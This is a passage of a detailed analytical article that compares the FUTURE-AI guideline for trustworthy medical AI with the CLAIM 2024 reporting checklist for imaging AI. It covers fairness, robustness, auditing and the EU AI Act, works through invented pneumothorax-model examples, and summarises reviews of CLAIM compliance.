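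This criterion can mislead because it doesn't account for who is ill. Suppose a screening programme tests 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and ten people in each group have cancer. The model finds nine of the men's cancers and none of the women's, and raises 40 false alarms in each group. It flags 4.9% of the men and 4.0% of the women, so the difference is 0.009 and the model passes easily. However, a perfect model would fail if the disease affected 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, because the difference would be 0.2. Lekadir and colleagues also name equalised odds, which compares sensitivity and false alarm rates between groups and would reveal the first model's failure to detect cancer in women. Developers can choose among these measures.

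The recommendation levels for fairness are also odd. The consortium highly recommends Fairness 3 for deployable tools but gives Fairness 2 the lower level at both stages. A team that never recorded its patients' ethnicity cannot test for ethnic bias. The explanation of Fairness 3 allows for this by qualifying bias detection with "when possible".

### Universality

The universality recommendations are meant to ensure that a tool works outside the place where its developers built it. Under Universality 1, the team states where it expects people to use the tool and how those places may differ. For an MRI model, one hospital may have scanners with a magnetic field above 1.5 tesla, while another has low-field scanners of 0.5 tesla. Under Universality 2, the team uses existing standards, such as BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, and DICOM, the standard format for medical images.

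Universality 3 is external testing, for which developers may use public collections such as the Cancer Imaging Archive. For the clinical evaluation, they should use several sites unless the tool is meant for only one. The paper's examples are three sites in one country and five sites in two countries. External testing and defining the setting are the only two of the four universality recommendations that the consortium highly recommends even for proof-of-concept tools.

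Under Universality 4, each hospital that adopts a tool should test it on local patients, compare its performance with that of local clinicians and check that it fits the way they work. If performance drops, the developers should recalibrate the model and retest it.

Recalibration may be necessary when a disease is less common where a model is used than where it was trained. Suppose developers trained a model at a specialist centre where one patient in three had the disease, and the model's scores are accurate probabilities there. A clinic then uses it on patients of whom one in 21 has the disease. The odds of disease are 1 to 2 at the centre and 1 to 20 at the clinic, so if the disease looks the same in both places, every patient's odds should be a tenth of what the model gives. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 at the centre but 1 to 10 at the clinic, which is a probability of about 9%.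 Without recalibration, the clinic's doctors would greatly overestimate their patients' risk.

Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that this advice conflicts with the law. They say current regulations prevent changes after release because a change would formally invalidate the manufacturer's original tests. They want future rules to permit local adjustments within limits set in advance.

### Traceability

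Traceability has six recommendations, more than any other principle. It covers the records and checks that let others follow a tool from development to daily use.

Traceability 1 is a risk management process that runs for the tool's whole life. The team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, decides on countermeasures and records all of this in a file. Some risks are technical, such as faulty hardware. Others come from people, such as a technician using a tool meant for physicians, or a doctor using it on patients with implants it wasn't meant to handle. Countermeasures range from an on-screen warning to shutting down the system. The paper gives a new assessment every six months as an example schedule.

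Traceability 2 covers documentation. Lekadir and colleagues suggest four kinds: a leaflet for patients and clinicians, a technical document for developers and regulators, a scientific publication that follows a reporting guideline, and the risk management file. A completed checklist such as CLAIM's would therefore support only the publication part of this recommendation.

Under Traceability 3, developers build automatic checks on the model's inputs and outputs. The software might reject a blurred scan or flag a physically implausible measurement. It should also give the user a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

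Traceability 4 is periodic auditing to catch drift, once or twice a year in the paper's examples. The glossary defines data drift as a change in the inputs and concept drift as a change in how inputs relate to outputs. A new scanner may cause data drift because its images look different. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the same scan may need a different answer, which is concept drift. The audit plan specifies the data, the measures and the auditor, which may be an internal team or an outside company.

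Annual audits can be too small to detect a problem. Suppose a tool once had a sensitivity of 90%, and in this year's audit it catches 40 of the hospital's 50 cancers, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%, so the hospital can't tell whether the tool has deteriorated or the drop is due to chance. With 200 cancers and the same 80% sensitivity, the interval would run from about 74% to 86%, and the decline would be clear. Lekadir and colleagues suggest how often to audit, but not how many cases to include.

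Under Traceability 5, developers should build in a log of how people use the tool. Typical entries contain the time, the user, an anonymised patient number, the model's output and the clinician's decision. Anyone investigating an error can then see whether the model was wrong or the clinician overruled a correct output.

Under Traceability 6, the hospital and the developer should decide who supervises, audits and maintains the tool, and who answers for its errors. They should also arrange compensation and support for patients harmed by those errors. The recommendation doesn't specify how to divide responsibility, and Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that liability remains an open question.

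### Usability

The usability recommendations cover two separate questions: whether people can work with the tool and whether it does any good.

Usability 1 comes first in practice. The team asks future users what they need and defines the tool's purpose, inputs and functions. It also considers human weaknesses, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. Lekadir and colleagues suggest that a varied group of stakeholders vote on which clinical problems matter most, so that a few enthusiasts do not steer the project towards their own preferences.

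Under Usability 2, developers build in human oversight so that a clinician can inspect, correct and overrule the result. Under Usability 3, they supply training for each kind of user, in formats and languages those users understand. The paper's examples of languages are English, Chinese and Swahili.

Usability 4 is a test with real users who had no part in building the tool. The team might measure user satisfaction, how long a diagnosis takes with and without the tool, and how quickly new users become competent. The users should differ in age, clinical role and ease with computers, since an interface that suits a young radiologist may be hard for an older nurse to use.

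Under Usability 5, the team evaluates whether the tool helps patients, clinicians or the hospital compared with current practice, and whether it does harm. FUTURE-AI's examples of an evaluation plan include a randomised trial and an "in silico" trial, which simulates clinical use on a computer. Of the two, only the randomised trial can show what happens to patients whose doctors used the tool, so it provides much stronger evidence.

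### Robustness

A robust model keeps its accuracy when the input data vary. Robustness is the only principle whose recommendations all have the higher level at both stages, so the consortium expects developers to address variation even in early experiments.

Under Robustness 1, the team lists everything that might make the data vary. The paper's examples include different scanner makes, tired operators, patients who move during the scan, and poorer images from busy emergency departments. Under Robustness 2, the team collects training data that reflect this variation. The first wording called for "diverse, heterogeneous data". Members changed this to "representative" because "heterogeneous" was ambiguous and because the data should match the patients the tool will serve. A diverse dataset, such as one with equal numbers of patients from ten countries, may not match the patients at a particular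 hospital.

Under Robustness 3, developers test the model in varied conditions. They can scan the same patient twice and see whether the model's answer changes, use images from several manufacturers' scanners, or add noise and blur to a clean scan. If the model fails, they try to repair it, for example by training it on altered copies of the images or by processing images from different scanners so that they look more alike.

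### Explainability

Explainability means that a tool gives clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its decisions. Under FUTURE-AI's Explainability 1, developers and users first decide whether they need an explanation. Lekadir and colleagues consider it unnecessary for software that only outlines an organ, where a doctor can see whether the outline is right, but critical for software that makes a diagnosis. If users need an explanation, the team chooses a form that suits them, such as a heat map for clinicians or, for patients, a ranking of the most important factors.

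Under Explainability 2, developers test the quality of the model's explanations. They first measure whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works and stays stable when the input changes slightly, then study its effect on users. An explanation can do harm if it persuades doctors to trust a wrong answer, so one suggested check compares clinicians' confidence and performance with and without the tool. Experts may also look for signs that the model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

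The consortium gives this test only the lower level of recommendation, even for deployable tools. A manufacturer can therefore follow every highly recommended item and still sell a diagnostic tool with heat maps that nobody has tested with doctors. Given the risk that Lekadir and colleagues describe, the lower level is hard to justify.

### General recommendations

The seven general recommendations apply across all the principles. General 1 is to involve stakeholders, including patients, nurses, ethicists and data managers, throughout the tool's life. One of the paper's examples is a one-day workshop with 15 participants from different disciplines.

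General 2 covers data privacy and protection against attacks. Developers might encrypt the data or use federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending their patients' data to one another. Under General 3, developers build a simple first version of the model, find its weaknesses and then address the risks they identified during design.

Under General 4, developers plan the evaluation by choosing test data, performance measures and something to compare the model with, such as a radiologist's reading or an existing tool. They must keep the test data well separated from the training data. Under General 6, they work with ethicists on problems specific to the application, such as a tool's emotional effect on children.

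General 7 concerns effects on society and the environment. For example, doctors may lose skills they no longer practise, and training large models uses energy. Teams can retrain staff whose work the tool changes, and reduce energy use by removing parts of a model that contribute little. The consortium gives General 7 the lower level at both stages.

### General 5 and the EU AI Act

Under General 5, developers find out which AI regulations apply to their tool. As an example, Lekadir and colleagues state that the European Union's AI Act classifies all healthcare AI as high risk, which is too broad. The claim appears in both the preprint and the *BMJ* version.

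The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can be high risk under the Act. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. These laws include the regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. A system is also high risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

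Whether a medical device meets the second condition depends mainly on its class. According to a table in guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III meet it. Ordinary devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, do not, and neither do devices that a hospital makes for its own use. Software that isn't a medical device, such as a program that books appointments, does not qualify through this route.

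For most commercial imaging AI, the paper's statement is still right in practice, because Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The error matters more to a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients, because the hospital could wrongly conclude that it must meet all the high-risk requirements.

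None of these requirements applies yet. The EU originally planned for all the Act's rules to apply by 2 August 2027. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. One reason was that manufacturers lacked technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

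Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the existing device regulations alone. Legislators made this change for machinery but not for medical devices, although the Commission had suggested it for devices too in a separate package, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because another product law already gives equal protection.

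Tools on the market before August 2028 will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. An update following an audit under Traceability 4 could be such a change. A manufacturer could then save money by leaving a deteriorating model alone, which would defeat the purpose of the recommendation.

### The levels and the order of work

Lekadir and colleagues also arrange the 30 recommendations in the order a team would carry them out. Ten belong to the design phase, five to development, eight to evaluation and seven to deployment. The table combines this order with the two levels.

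| Phase | Highly recommended for both kinds of tool | Highly recommended for deployable tools only | Recommended for both kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | General 1 (stakeholders), Usability 1 (intended use), Universality 1 (clinical settings), Robustness 1 (data variation), Fairness 1 (sources of bias), Explainability 1 (need for explanations) | General 6 (ethics), Traceability 1 (risk management) | General 7 (social and environmental effects), Universality 2 (standards) |
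| Development | Robustness 2 (representative data), General 2 (privacy and security), General 3 (measures against risks) | Usability 2 (human oversight) | Fairness 2 (patient and data attributes) |
| Evaluation | General 4 (evaluation plan), Universality 3 (external testing), Robustness 3 (robustness tests), Traceability 2 (documentation) | Fairness 3 (bias tests), Usability 4 (user tests), Usability 5 (clinical benefit and safety) | Explainability 2 (tests of explanations) |
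| Deployment | None | Universality 4 (local testing), Traceability 3 (quality control), Traceability 4 (audits), Traceability 5 (logging), Traceability 6 (governance), Usability 3 (training), General 5 (regulation) | None |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 4 |

The consortium highly recommends 13 items for proof-of-concept tools and 26 for deployable ones. The 26 include all seven deployment items, which are only recommended for proof-of-concept tools. This makes sense because a research model that no clinic uses has no users to train and no errors to log.

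Some of the other choices are more debatable. For an experiment, the consortium highly recommends external testing but only recommends testing for bias. A research team could therefore publish a model that works well at five hospitals without checking whether it works as well for women as for men. A team with little time will probably start with the highly recommended steps.

The diagram puts compliance with regulations in the last phase, although Lekadir and colleagues advise developers to identify the applicable rules early. The evaluation plan appears in the third phase, after the team has collected its data and trained the model, but it has to set test data aside before training. A sensible team would therefore read the whole list before starting and use the phases as a guide to when to finish each task.

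### Flexibility, thresholds and cost

FUTURE-AI lists what developers should do but seldom explains how, and almost never specifies how much. The parity range, the yearly audits and the three or five test sites are examples that a team may replace. A developer who tests a model on one public dataset of 50 scans and a developer who tests it at ten hospitals in four countries can both claim to have followed Universality 3. FUTURE-AI also sets no pass mark for robustness or for acceptable gaps between groups.

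FUTURE-AI deliberately leaves the choice of methods to developers. In the survey round, members objected most to recommendations that prescribed methods. Lekadir and colleagues argue that no single approach can suit radiology, genomics and mobile health apps, and that for many of the recommendations no standard exists yet or the standard may change. A team that needs to protect personal data, for instance, can remove identifying details, encrypt the data or use federated learning, depending on the project. Under most of the principles, the first recommendation is therefore that developers work out what their own application needs.

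The argument is convincing for methods, since a guideline that fixed the technique for correcting bias would soon be out of date, but it is less convincing for quantities. The consortium could have asked developers to set and justify their own thresholds before testing. General 4 comes close, because it recommends a plan with suitable measures, but a plan can name a measure without stating what result would count as failure. A team could then decide after seeing the results that they were good enough.

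The guideline is also vague about who does what. Lekadir and colleagues make everyone involved jointly responsible, with roles that vary by project. A developer can write a training manual alone, but it needs the hospital's cooperation to test a tool on local patients, run yearly audits or log clinicians' decisions. A small company whose customers refuse to share data would have trouble following several of the recommendations the consortium rates most highly for deployable tools.

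Lekadir and colleagues also accept that following the guideline may be expensive, and that the expense could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. They suggest that organisations share the cost. They argue that starting early may save money, because a team that discovers a problem after building its tool often has to rebuild large parts of it. That is plausible for design decisions such as which patients to include, but they give no figures for the expense or the savings.

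## Where the two sets of requirements overlap and differ

CLAIM covers how a study is reported, while FUTURE-AI covers the work itself. The difference is clearest in external testing. Authors who never tested their model at another hospital can still satisfy item 33 of CLAIM by noting the gap as a limitation and justifying it. They would still not be following Universality 3 of FUTURE-AI, which highly recommends the test itself, even for a proof-of-concept tool.

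A team can also follow FUTURE-AI here without meeting CLAIM's requirements. Suppose it tests its model at a second hospital but cuts the result from the paper to meet a word limit. The team has done what Universality 3 recommends, but the paper does not satisfy item 33. Anyone who reads only the paper will probably conclude that the team did no external test.

Reviewers meet this problem whenever they apply FUTURE-AI to published studies. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of large image models that teams can adapt to many tasks, marked each of the six principles as "reported" or "not reported". A principle counted as reported if a study described at least one relevant design choice, test or feature of the tool. The review did not judge the quality of these, so it in effect used a conduct guideline as a reporting guideline. By this method, a team that tested its model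 on ten blurred X-rays would get the same mark for robustness as a team that tested its model on scanners from five manufacturers.

### The requirements side by side

The table sorts the main subjects by whether both documents cover them or only one does.

| Subject | CLAIM 2024: what the paper should state | FUTURE-AI: what the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by both** | | |
| Intended use | The model's purpose and clinical role (items 3, 6, 41) | Work out the purpose with future users (Usability 1) |
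| Data sources | Where the data came from and how well they match the intended patients (item 7) | Train on data that represent those patients (Robustness 2) |
| Patient characteristics | Age, sex and illness in each partition (item 36) | Record them and use them to look for bias (Fairness 2, 3) |
| External testing | A description of the test, or a reason for its absence (item 33) | Do the test (Universality 3) |
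| Robustness | How results change with assumptions and starting conditions (item 30) | List real variations in the data, then test the model against them (Robustness 1, 3) |
| Explainability | The methods and how the authors checked them, if they used any (item 31) | Decide with users whether they need explanations, then test these (Explainability 1, 2) |
| Privacy | How the authors removed patients' identities (item 11) | Protect the data and the tool throughout its life (General 2) |
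| **Only in CLAIM** | | |
| Level of data separation | Patient, series or image (item 20) | No level given; General 4 only recommends separating test data from training data |
| Size of the test set | The number and the reason for it (item 21) | Nothing |
| Missing data | How the authors handled gaps (item 12) | Only gaps in patients' attributes (Fairness 2) |
| Disagreement between annotators | How much, and how the authors resolved it (item 18) | Only an example of variation under Robustness 3 |
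| Hyperparameters | Every value (item 25) | Only an example of what technical documents contain (Traceability 2) |
| Starting weights | Their source (item 24) | Nothing |
| Software versions | Names and version numbers (item 23) | Nothing |
| **Only in FUTURE-AI** | | |
| Risk management | Nothing | Keep a risk file for the tool's whole life (Traceability 1) |
| Audits | Nothing | Retest the tool regularly (Traceability 4) |
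| Logging | Nothing | Record how people use the tool (Traceability 5) |
| Governance | Nothing | Decide who supervises the tool and who answers for errors (Traceability 6) |
| User training | Only the training of people who prepare or label the data (items 10, 16) | Train the tool's users (Usability 3) |
| Usability tests | Nothing | Try the tool with independent users (Usability 4) |
| Local validity | Nothing | Test the tool at each hospital that adopts it (Universality 4) |

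The seven subjects that the two guidelines share differ more than their names suggest, most of all robustness. A team can satisfy CLAIM item 30 by retraining its model from several random starts, but this does not show how the model handles blurred images or a different make of scanner, which the FUTURE-AI recommendations cover.

A team that never considered explainability can answer Not Applicable to CLAIM item 31, whereas FUTURE-AI's Explainability 1 applies to every team. On privacy, the commentary on CLAIM item 11 and the examples for FUTURE-AI's General 2 both name HIPAA and the GDPR, the main American and European privacy laws. But item 11 concerns removing names from research images, which is done once, while General 2 involves protecting a tool for as long as hospitals use it.

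The two guidelines match most closely on patient characteristics. A team that records its patients' age, sex and ethnicity under FUTURE-AI's Fairness 2 has most of what it needs to answer CLAIM item 36.

CLAIM is stricter about the level at which data are separated. As a practical step for Universality 3, FUTURE-AI asks developers to confirm, yes or no, that they used no evaluation data in training. A team that split its data by image could honestly answer yes, even if the same patients were in both sets. CLAIM's Item 20 would reveal the mistake because it asks for the level at which the sets are separated, such as image or patient.

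Most of the subjects found only in CLAIM are details that another researcher needs to check or repeat a result, while most of those found only in FUTURE-AI concern what happens after a study ends, too late to be included in its paper.

### A pneumothorax model from one hospital

An invented study shows how much the two assessments can differ. A team at one hospital builds a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. The team takes one X-ray from each of 10,000 patients in the hospital's archive and uses 8,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The AUC on the test set is 0.94. The methods section is complete, and the authors state that they did no external test because they had no access to another hospital's images.

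| What the team did | CLAIM 2024 | FUTURE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the model should move urgent X-rays up the worklist, without consulting emergency staff | Items 3 and 6 met | Usability 1 partly met |
| Used images from two X-ray machines at one hospital and described both | Items 7 and 13 met | Robustness 2 not met |
| Reported the AUC by age and sex, but never listed possible sources of bias | Items 36 and 37 met | Fairness 1 not met |
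| Had two radiologists label each test image and a third settle disagreements, and reported how often they disagreed | Items 14 to 18 met | No equivalent |
| Split the data by patient and explained the size of the test set | Items 19 to 21 met | General 4 met |
| Retrained the model from five random starts | Item 30 met | Robustness 1 and 3 not met |
| Provided no explanations and never asked doctors whether they wanted any | Item 31 not applicable | Explainability 1 not met |
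| Tested the model only at its own hospital and said so | Item 33 arguable | Universality 3 not met |
| Removed patients' identities and kept the data on a secure server | Item 11 met | General 2 met |
| Published full technical details, but no leaflet for users and no risk file | Items 22 to 26 met | Traceability 2 partly met |

Three CLAIM items do not apply because the team used no ensemble (item 27), gave no explanations (item 31) and ran no clinical trial (item 34). The paper reports 40 of the other 41, or all 41 if its admission about external testing counts as an answer to item 33.

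FUTURE-AI highly recommends 13 items for a proof-of-concept tool. The team fully followed two, General 2 and General 4, partly followed five, and did not follow the other six. Two of the partly followed items are in the table. The other three are General 1, because the team consulted radiologists but no patients or emergency staff; Universality 1, because it named its own hospital as the setting without considering how others differ; and General 3, because it had identified few risks to address.

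The paper would therefore do well against CLAIM and poorly against FUTURE-AI. Both assessments would be right, because the paper is honest and clear but is weak evidence that the model would work anywhere else.

The team cannot answer that question from its statistics. If 100 of the 1,000 test patients have a pneumothorax, the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 0.97. That interval accounts for chance in which of this hospital's patients ended up in the test set, but not for the different patients or machines at another hospital.

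A complete paper can also hide a weakness that its authors did not know about. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by putting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. A model trained on an archive may partly learn to recognise drains. Suppose 60 of the 100 test patients with a pneumothorax already have one. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for patients with and without drains, weighted by their numbers. An AUC of 0.99 for those with drains and 0.865 for those without would give:

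0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.865 = 0.94

The lower figure matters more because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. Item 38 would not reveal the problem, because researchers can only report on groups they thought to examine, and this team examined age and sex.

FUTURE-AI gives the team a better chance of finding the problem early, because an emergency doctor who helped to list the sources of variation would probably mention drains. External testing could miss the problem. If 60% of the pneumothorax patients at the second hospital also had drains, the AUC there would again be 0.94, other things being equal. If only 20% had them, the AUC would fall to 0.89, and the team would know that something was wrong but not the cause.

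### A well-run tool with a thin paper

Suppose a company sells another pneumothorax detector. It planned the tool with emergency doctors, nurses and patients, trained it on representative data and tested it at five hospitals in two countries. Each hospital that buys the tool tests it on local patients before using it. The company trains the users, logs the tool's outputs and the doctors' decisions, and audits its performance every year. The company follows nearly everything that the FUTURE-AI consortium highly recommends for a deployable tool.

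The company's only publication is a three-page conference paper. It describes the clinical problem and the purpose of the tool, names the hospitals that supplied the data, gives the AUC at each test site, discusses clinical use and acknowledges the funding. A generous reader could tick about ten of CLAIM's 44 items. The paper omits who labelled the images, whether they disagreed, and how the company divided the data, chose the test set size and trained the model.

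Much of this information may be in the technical documents that the company keeps under Traceability 2, but the recommendation does not require the company to publish them. A hospital considering buying the tool can ask to see these documents, but journal readers usually can't.

Outsiders therefore can't see the company's good practice, and a careless competitor could publish the same three pages and look just as good. A hospital choosing between the university's model and the company's tool should still prefer the company's, as long as the hospital sees the technical documents and the audit results.

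### Scope, users, timing and vocabulary

In their review of guidance for AI in radiology, Ochman and colleagues describe documents such as CLAIM and FUTURE-AI as "complementary rather than interchangeable". They scored the quality of the CLAIM update and 15 other documents, but did not score FUTURE-AI because it is not specific to imaging.

This difference in scope lets CLAIM be more specific. Since every study under CLAIM uses medical images, item 13 can mention slice thickness and MRI sequences. FUTURE-AI also has to suit phone apps and models that use blood tests, so Robustness 1 covers "sources of data variation" in general and mentions scanners only in its examples. *A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) applies FUTURE-AI's six principles to imaging again. FUTURE-AI also covers radiomics tools, an area of imaging that the CLAIM panel left to other guidelines.

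The documents also have different users. Tejani and colleagues describe CLAIM as an educational tool for authors and reviewers. FUTURE-AI is for developers, hospitals and regulators, and some of its recommendations apply to staff who may never write a paper. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, notes that several of the recommendations translate almost word for word into sonographers' duties. These include checking the tool's inputs and outputs, auditing for drift and logging predictions.

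Authors normally complete the CLAIM form once for each paper. According to *AID-RT*, reporting guidelines of this kind are not meant to support the routine use of a model. FUTURE-AI applies from the first design meeting until the hospital stops using the tool. An older paper may therefore describe a version that hospitals no longer use. For example, if a company updates its model after each of two audits, hospitals are using the third version, but the AUC and hyperparameters in the paper are those of the first. Hospitals can find out how the current version performs only from the technical documents, which should record audits and updates.

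CLAIM has the same 44 items for an early feasibility study as for a large trial, and authors mark those that don't apply. In FUTURE-AI, many recommendations become stronger when a tool is ready for patients. Lekadir and colleagues also provide a self-assessment checklist on the project's website, but a completed one should not be treated as a CLAIM checklist, because its questions are about the tool.

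CLAIM 2024 discourages the word "validation", but FUTURE-AI uses it often. FUTURE-AI calls testing on outside data "technical validation", and it names the third phase of the work "validation" in its text and "evaluation" in its diagram. A team that copies these terms into a paper will go against CLAIM's advice.

The two guidelines use "reference" differently. CLAIM's reference standard supplies the correct answers, while the "reference method" in FUTURE-AI's General 4 is something to compare the model with, such as an existing AI tool. A team could name a reference method in its evaluation plan and wrongly think it had covered the reference standard. FUTURE-AI has no recommendation about justifying the reference standard.

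### Experts on both panels

The published name lists of the two expert groups have 12 people in common, so the groups' agreement on the shared subjects is not fully independent confirmation. John Mongan is an author of both documents. The other 11 were members of both the CLAIM panel and the FUTURE-AI consortium: Folkert Asselbergs, Tessa Cook, Judy Gichoya, Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer, Curtis Langlotz, Lena Maier-Hein, Kostas Marias, Luis Martí-Bonmatí, Nikolaos Papanikolaou, Fred Prior and Carol Wu.

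These 12 make up about 15% of the 79 people involved in CLAIM 2024 and 10% of the 117 involved in FUTURE-AI. Most people belonged to only one group, but some of the 12 were influential. Marias, Martí-Bonmatí and Papanikolaou were among the 15 people who wrote FUTURE-AI's first set of recommendations. Both documents also refer readers to the same guide to choosing performance measures, *Metrics Reloaded*, whose first author is Maier-Hein.

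The FUTURE-AI consortium searched for existing reporting guidelines while it was drafting, and it cites CLAIM. Neither group had substantial direct involvement from patients. Tejani and colleagues mention no patients on the CLAIM panel, and Lekadir and colleagues state that involving patients and the public directly was not feasible without dedicated funding.

Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025) scored the same papers against both documents in their review, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, and called the two "independent but complementary". The documents are complementary, but "independent" is too strong, since the review's co-authors include Jacob Visser from the CLAIM panel and three members of the FUTURE-AI consortium, Martijn Starmans, Stefan Klein and Wiro Niessen.

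The agreement between CLAIM 2024 and FUTURE-AI adds little to the evidence for their shared requirements, though it does not make those requirements wrong. The evidence for external testing, for example, would be just as strong if neither document mentioned it.

### Where one document leads to the other

The two documents connect at FUTURE-AI's Traceability 2 recommendation, which suggests a publication that should follow a reporting guideline. CLAIM is an obvious candidate for an imaging study, but FUTURE-AI cites it only in the introduction. The example given for Traceability 2 is TRIPOD-AI, the guideline for prediction models, and the reference is to the 2021 plan for TRIPOD-AI instead of the finished guideline.

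The 2021 version of FUTURE-AI had the same gap, although it was about imaging alone. There, Lekadir and colleagues recommended TRIPOD-AI, which did not yet exist, and the Radiomics Quality Score, a tool for judging the methods of radiomics studies, but not CLAIM, which had been available for more than a year. The connection is also one-way, because the 2024 update of CLAIM does not cite FUTURE-AI.

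Much of the work done under FUTURE-AI can be used to fill in the CLAIM checklist. The list of scanner differences from Robustness 1 helps with item 13, the evaluation plan from General 4 with items 19 and 28, and the bias tests from Fairness 3 with items 37 and 38. In turn, a paper that follows CLAIM fully already contains most of what a technical document needs about the data, the model and its limitations.

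Some CLAIM items need records that a team following only FUTURE-AI might not keep, most clearly records of annotator disagreement. If two radiologists discuss each X-ray and enter a single agreed label, nobody can later work out how often they first disagreed. The team has to save the separate readings when it labels the images, long before the publication stage of Traceability 2.

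## How compliance with CLAIM is measured and what audits have found

Literature reviewers often audit the papers on a topic by scoring them against CLAIM, although its developers did not intend it as a scoring system.

### Score and compliance

Auditors use two measures. The CLAIM score is the number of items a paper reports. CLAIM compliance is that number as a percentage of the items that apply to the paper:

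compliance = reported items ÷ (all items − items that do not apply)

If a paper reports 26 of the 42 items on the 2020 list and six others do not apply to it, its score is 26, or 62% of the list, but its compliance is 26 ÷ 36, or 72%. The two measures can rank papers differently. If all 42 items apply to a second paper and it reports 28, it has a higher score but a lower compliance, 67%.

Compliance is the fairer measure because some papers have nothing to report under certain items. For example, *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* points out that a team testing a commercial product in a clinic is unlikely to know how the developer set the model's starting values. But compliance depends on which items the auditor excuses. If the auditor of the first paper also excused four of its ten missing items, the paper's compliance would rise from 72% to 81%.

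### The umbrella review of 2025

The largest collection of CLAIM audits is *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), an umbrella review, or review of reviews, by Koçak, Köse and colleagues, radiologists in Türkiye. They searched three databases up to August 2024 for reviews that had applied the 2020 version of CLAIM. They excluded checklists that researchers had filled in for their own papers. Few researchers publish these, according to *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology.

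They found 33 reviews with 1,458 study evaluations. Their closer analysis needed the answer to every item for every paper, which 15 reviews supplied, 13 of them from the first group. Together, these 15 reviews covered 421 unique studies published between 1997 and 2024.

| Measure | Source of the data | Studies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM score (out of 42) | Averages from 26 reviews | 874 | 25 | 26 |
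| CLAIM compliance | Averages from 18 reviews | 993 | 63% | 66% |
| CLAIM score (out of 42) | Individual papers | 421 | Not given | 26 |
| CLAIM compliance | Individual papers | 421 | Not given | 68% |

A typical paper leaves out about a third of what it should report. About one in ten reports less than half: 47 of the 421 papers scored below 21, and 40 had compliance below 50%. Across the reviews, average scores ranged from 20 to 40 and average compliance from 41% to 81%.

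The median of 68% probably overstates compliance, because Koçak and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported. It also depends heavily on a single review of AI for identifying brain tumours, which supplied 222 of the 421 papers, so one team of raters assessed more than half of them. Many of the papers also appeared before CLAIM existed, and compliance was somewhat higher among the later ones.

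### The eleven items most often missing

Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers they applied to. The table gives each item's number in both versions of CLAIM, because Koçak and colleagues used the 2020 numbering.

| Item | 2020 | 2024 | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | 12 | 11 | How the team protected the patients' privacy |
| Missing data | 13 | 12 | Whether the team dropped patients with incomplete records or filled the gaps with estimates |
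| Sample size | 19 | 21 | Whether the team planned for a precise result or used whatever cases it had |
| Statistical uncertainty | 29 | 29 | How much of the result could be luck |
| Explainability methods | 31 | 31 | Whether the model responds to the disease or to something else in the image |
| Flow of patients | 33 | 35 | How many patients each exclusion removed, and whether easy cases remained |
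| Patient characteristics in each partition | 34 | 36 | Whether the patients resemble the reader's own, and whether the test group differed from the training group |
| Diagnostic accuracy and its precision | 36 | 38 | How reliably the model separates sick patients from healthy ones |
| Failure analysis | 37 | 39 | Which kinds of case the model gets wrong |
| Registration | 40 | 34 | Whether the authors changed their aims after seeing the results |
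| Study protocol | 41 | 42 | The full plan, which another team needs to repeat the study |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. Failing to report de-identification, for example, does not make a paper less believable. *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* expresses most concern about missing information on patient flow, patient characteristics, statistical uncertainty and failure analysis.

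The table omits an important item, the level of data separation (item 21 in 2020, item 20 today), because raters marked it as not applicable in at least half of the papers. Not reporting it therefore did not lower those papers' compliance. These ratings are hard to justify, since every team that divides its data does so at some level. Most of them could have come from the brain tumour review alone.

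Koçak and colleagues measured how reporting of CLAIM items changed from 2020, when CLAIM appeared, to 2024. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no trend. Reporting improved slightly for sample size (0.25) and the flow of patients (0.20), but became worse for preprocessing (−0.22) and the model's implications for clinical practice (−0.30).

### Journal rank and radiology subfield

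Papers in prominent journals reported more. Koçak and colleagues ranked journals by impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles, and divided the ranking into quarters. In their logistic regression, papers in the top quarter had about four times the odds of being in the upper half for score, and about twice the odds of being in the upper half for compliance, compared with papers outside the ranked journals.

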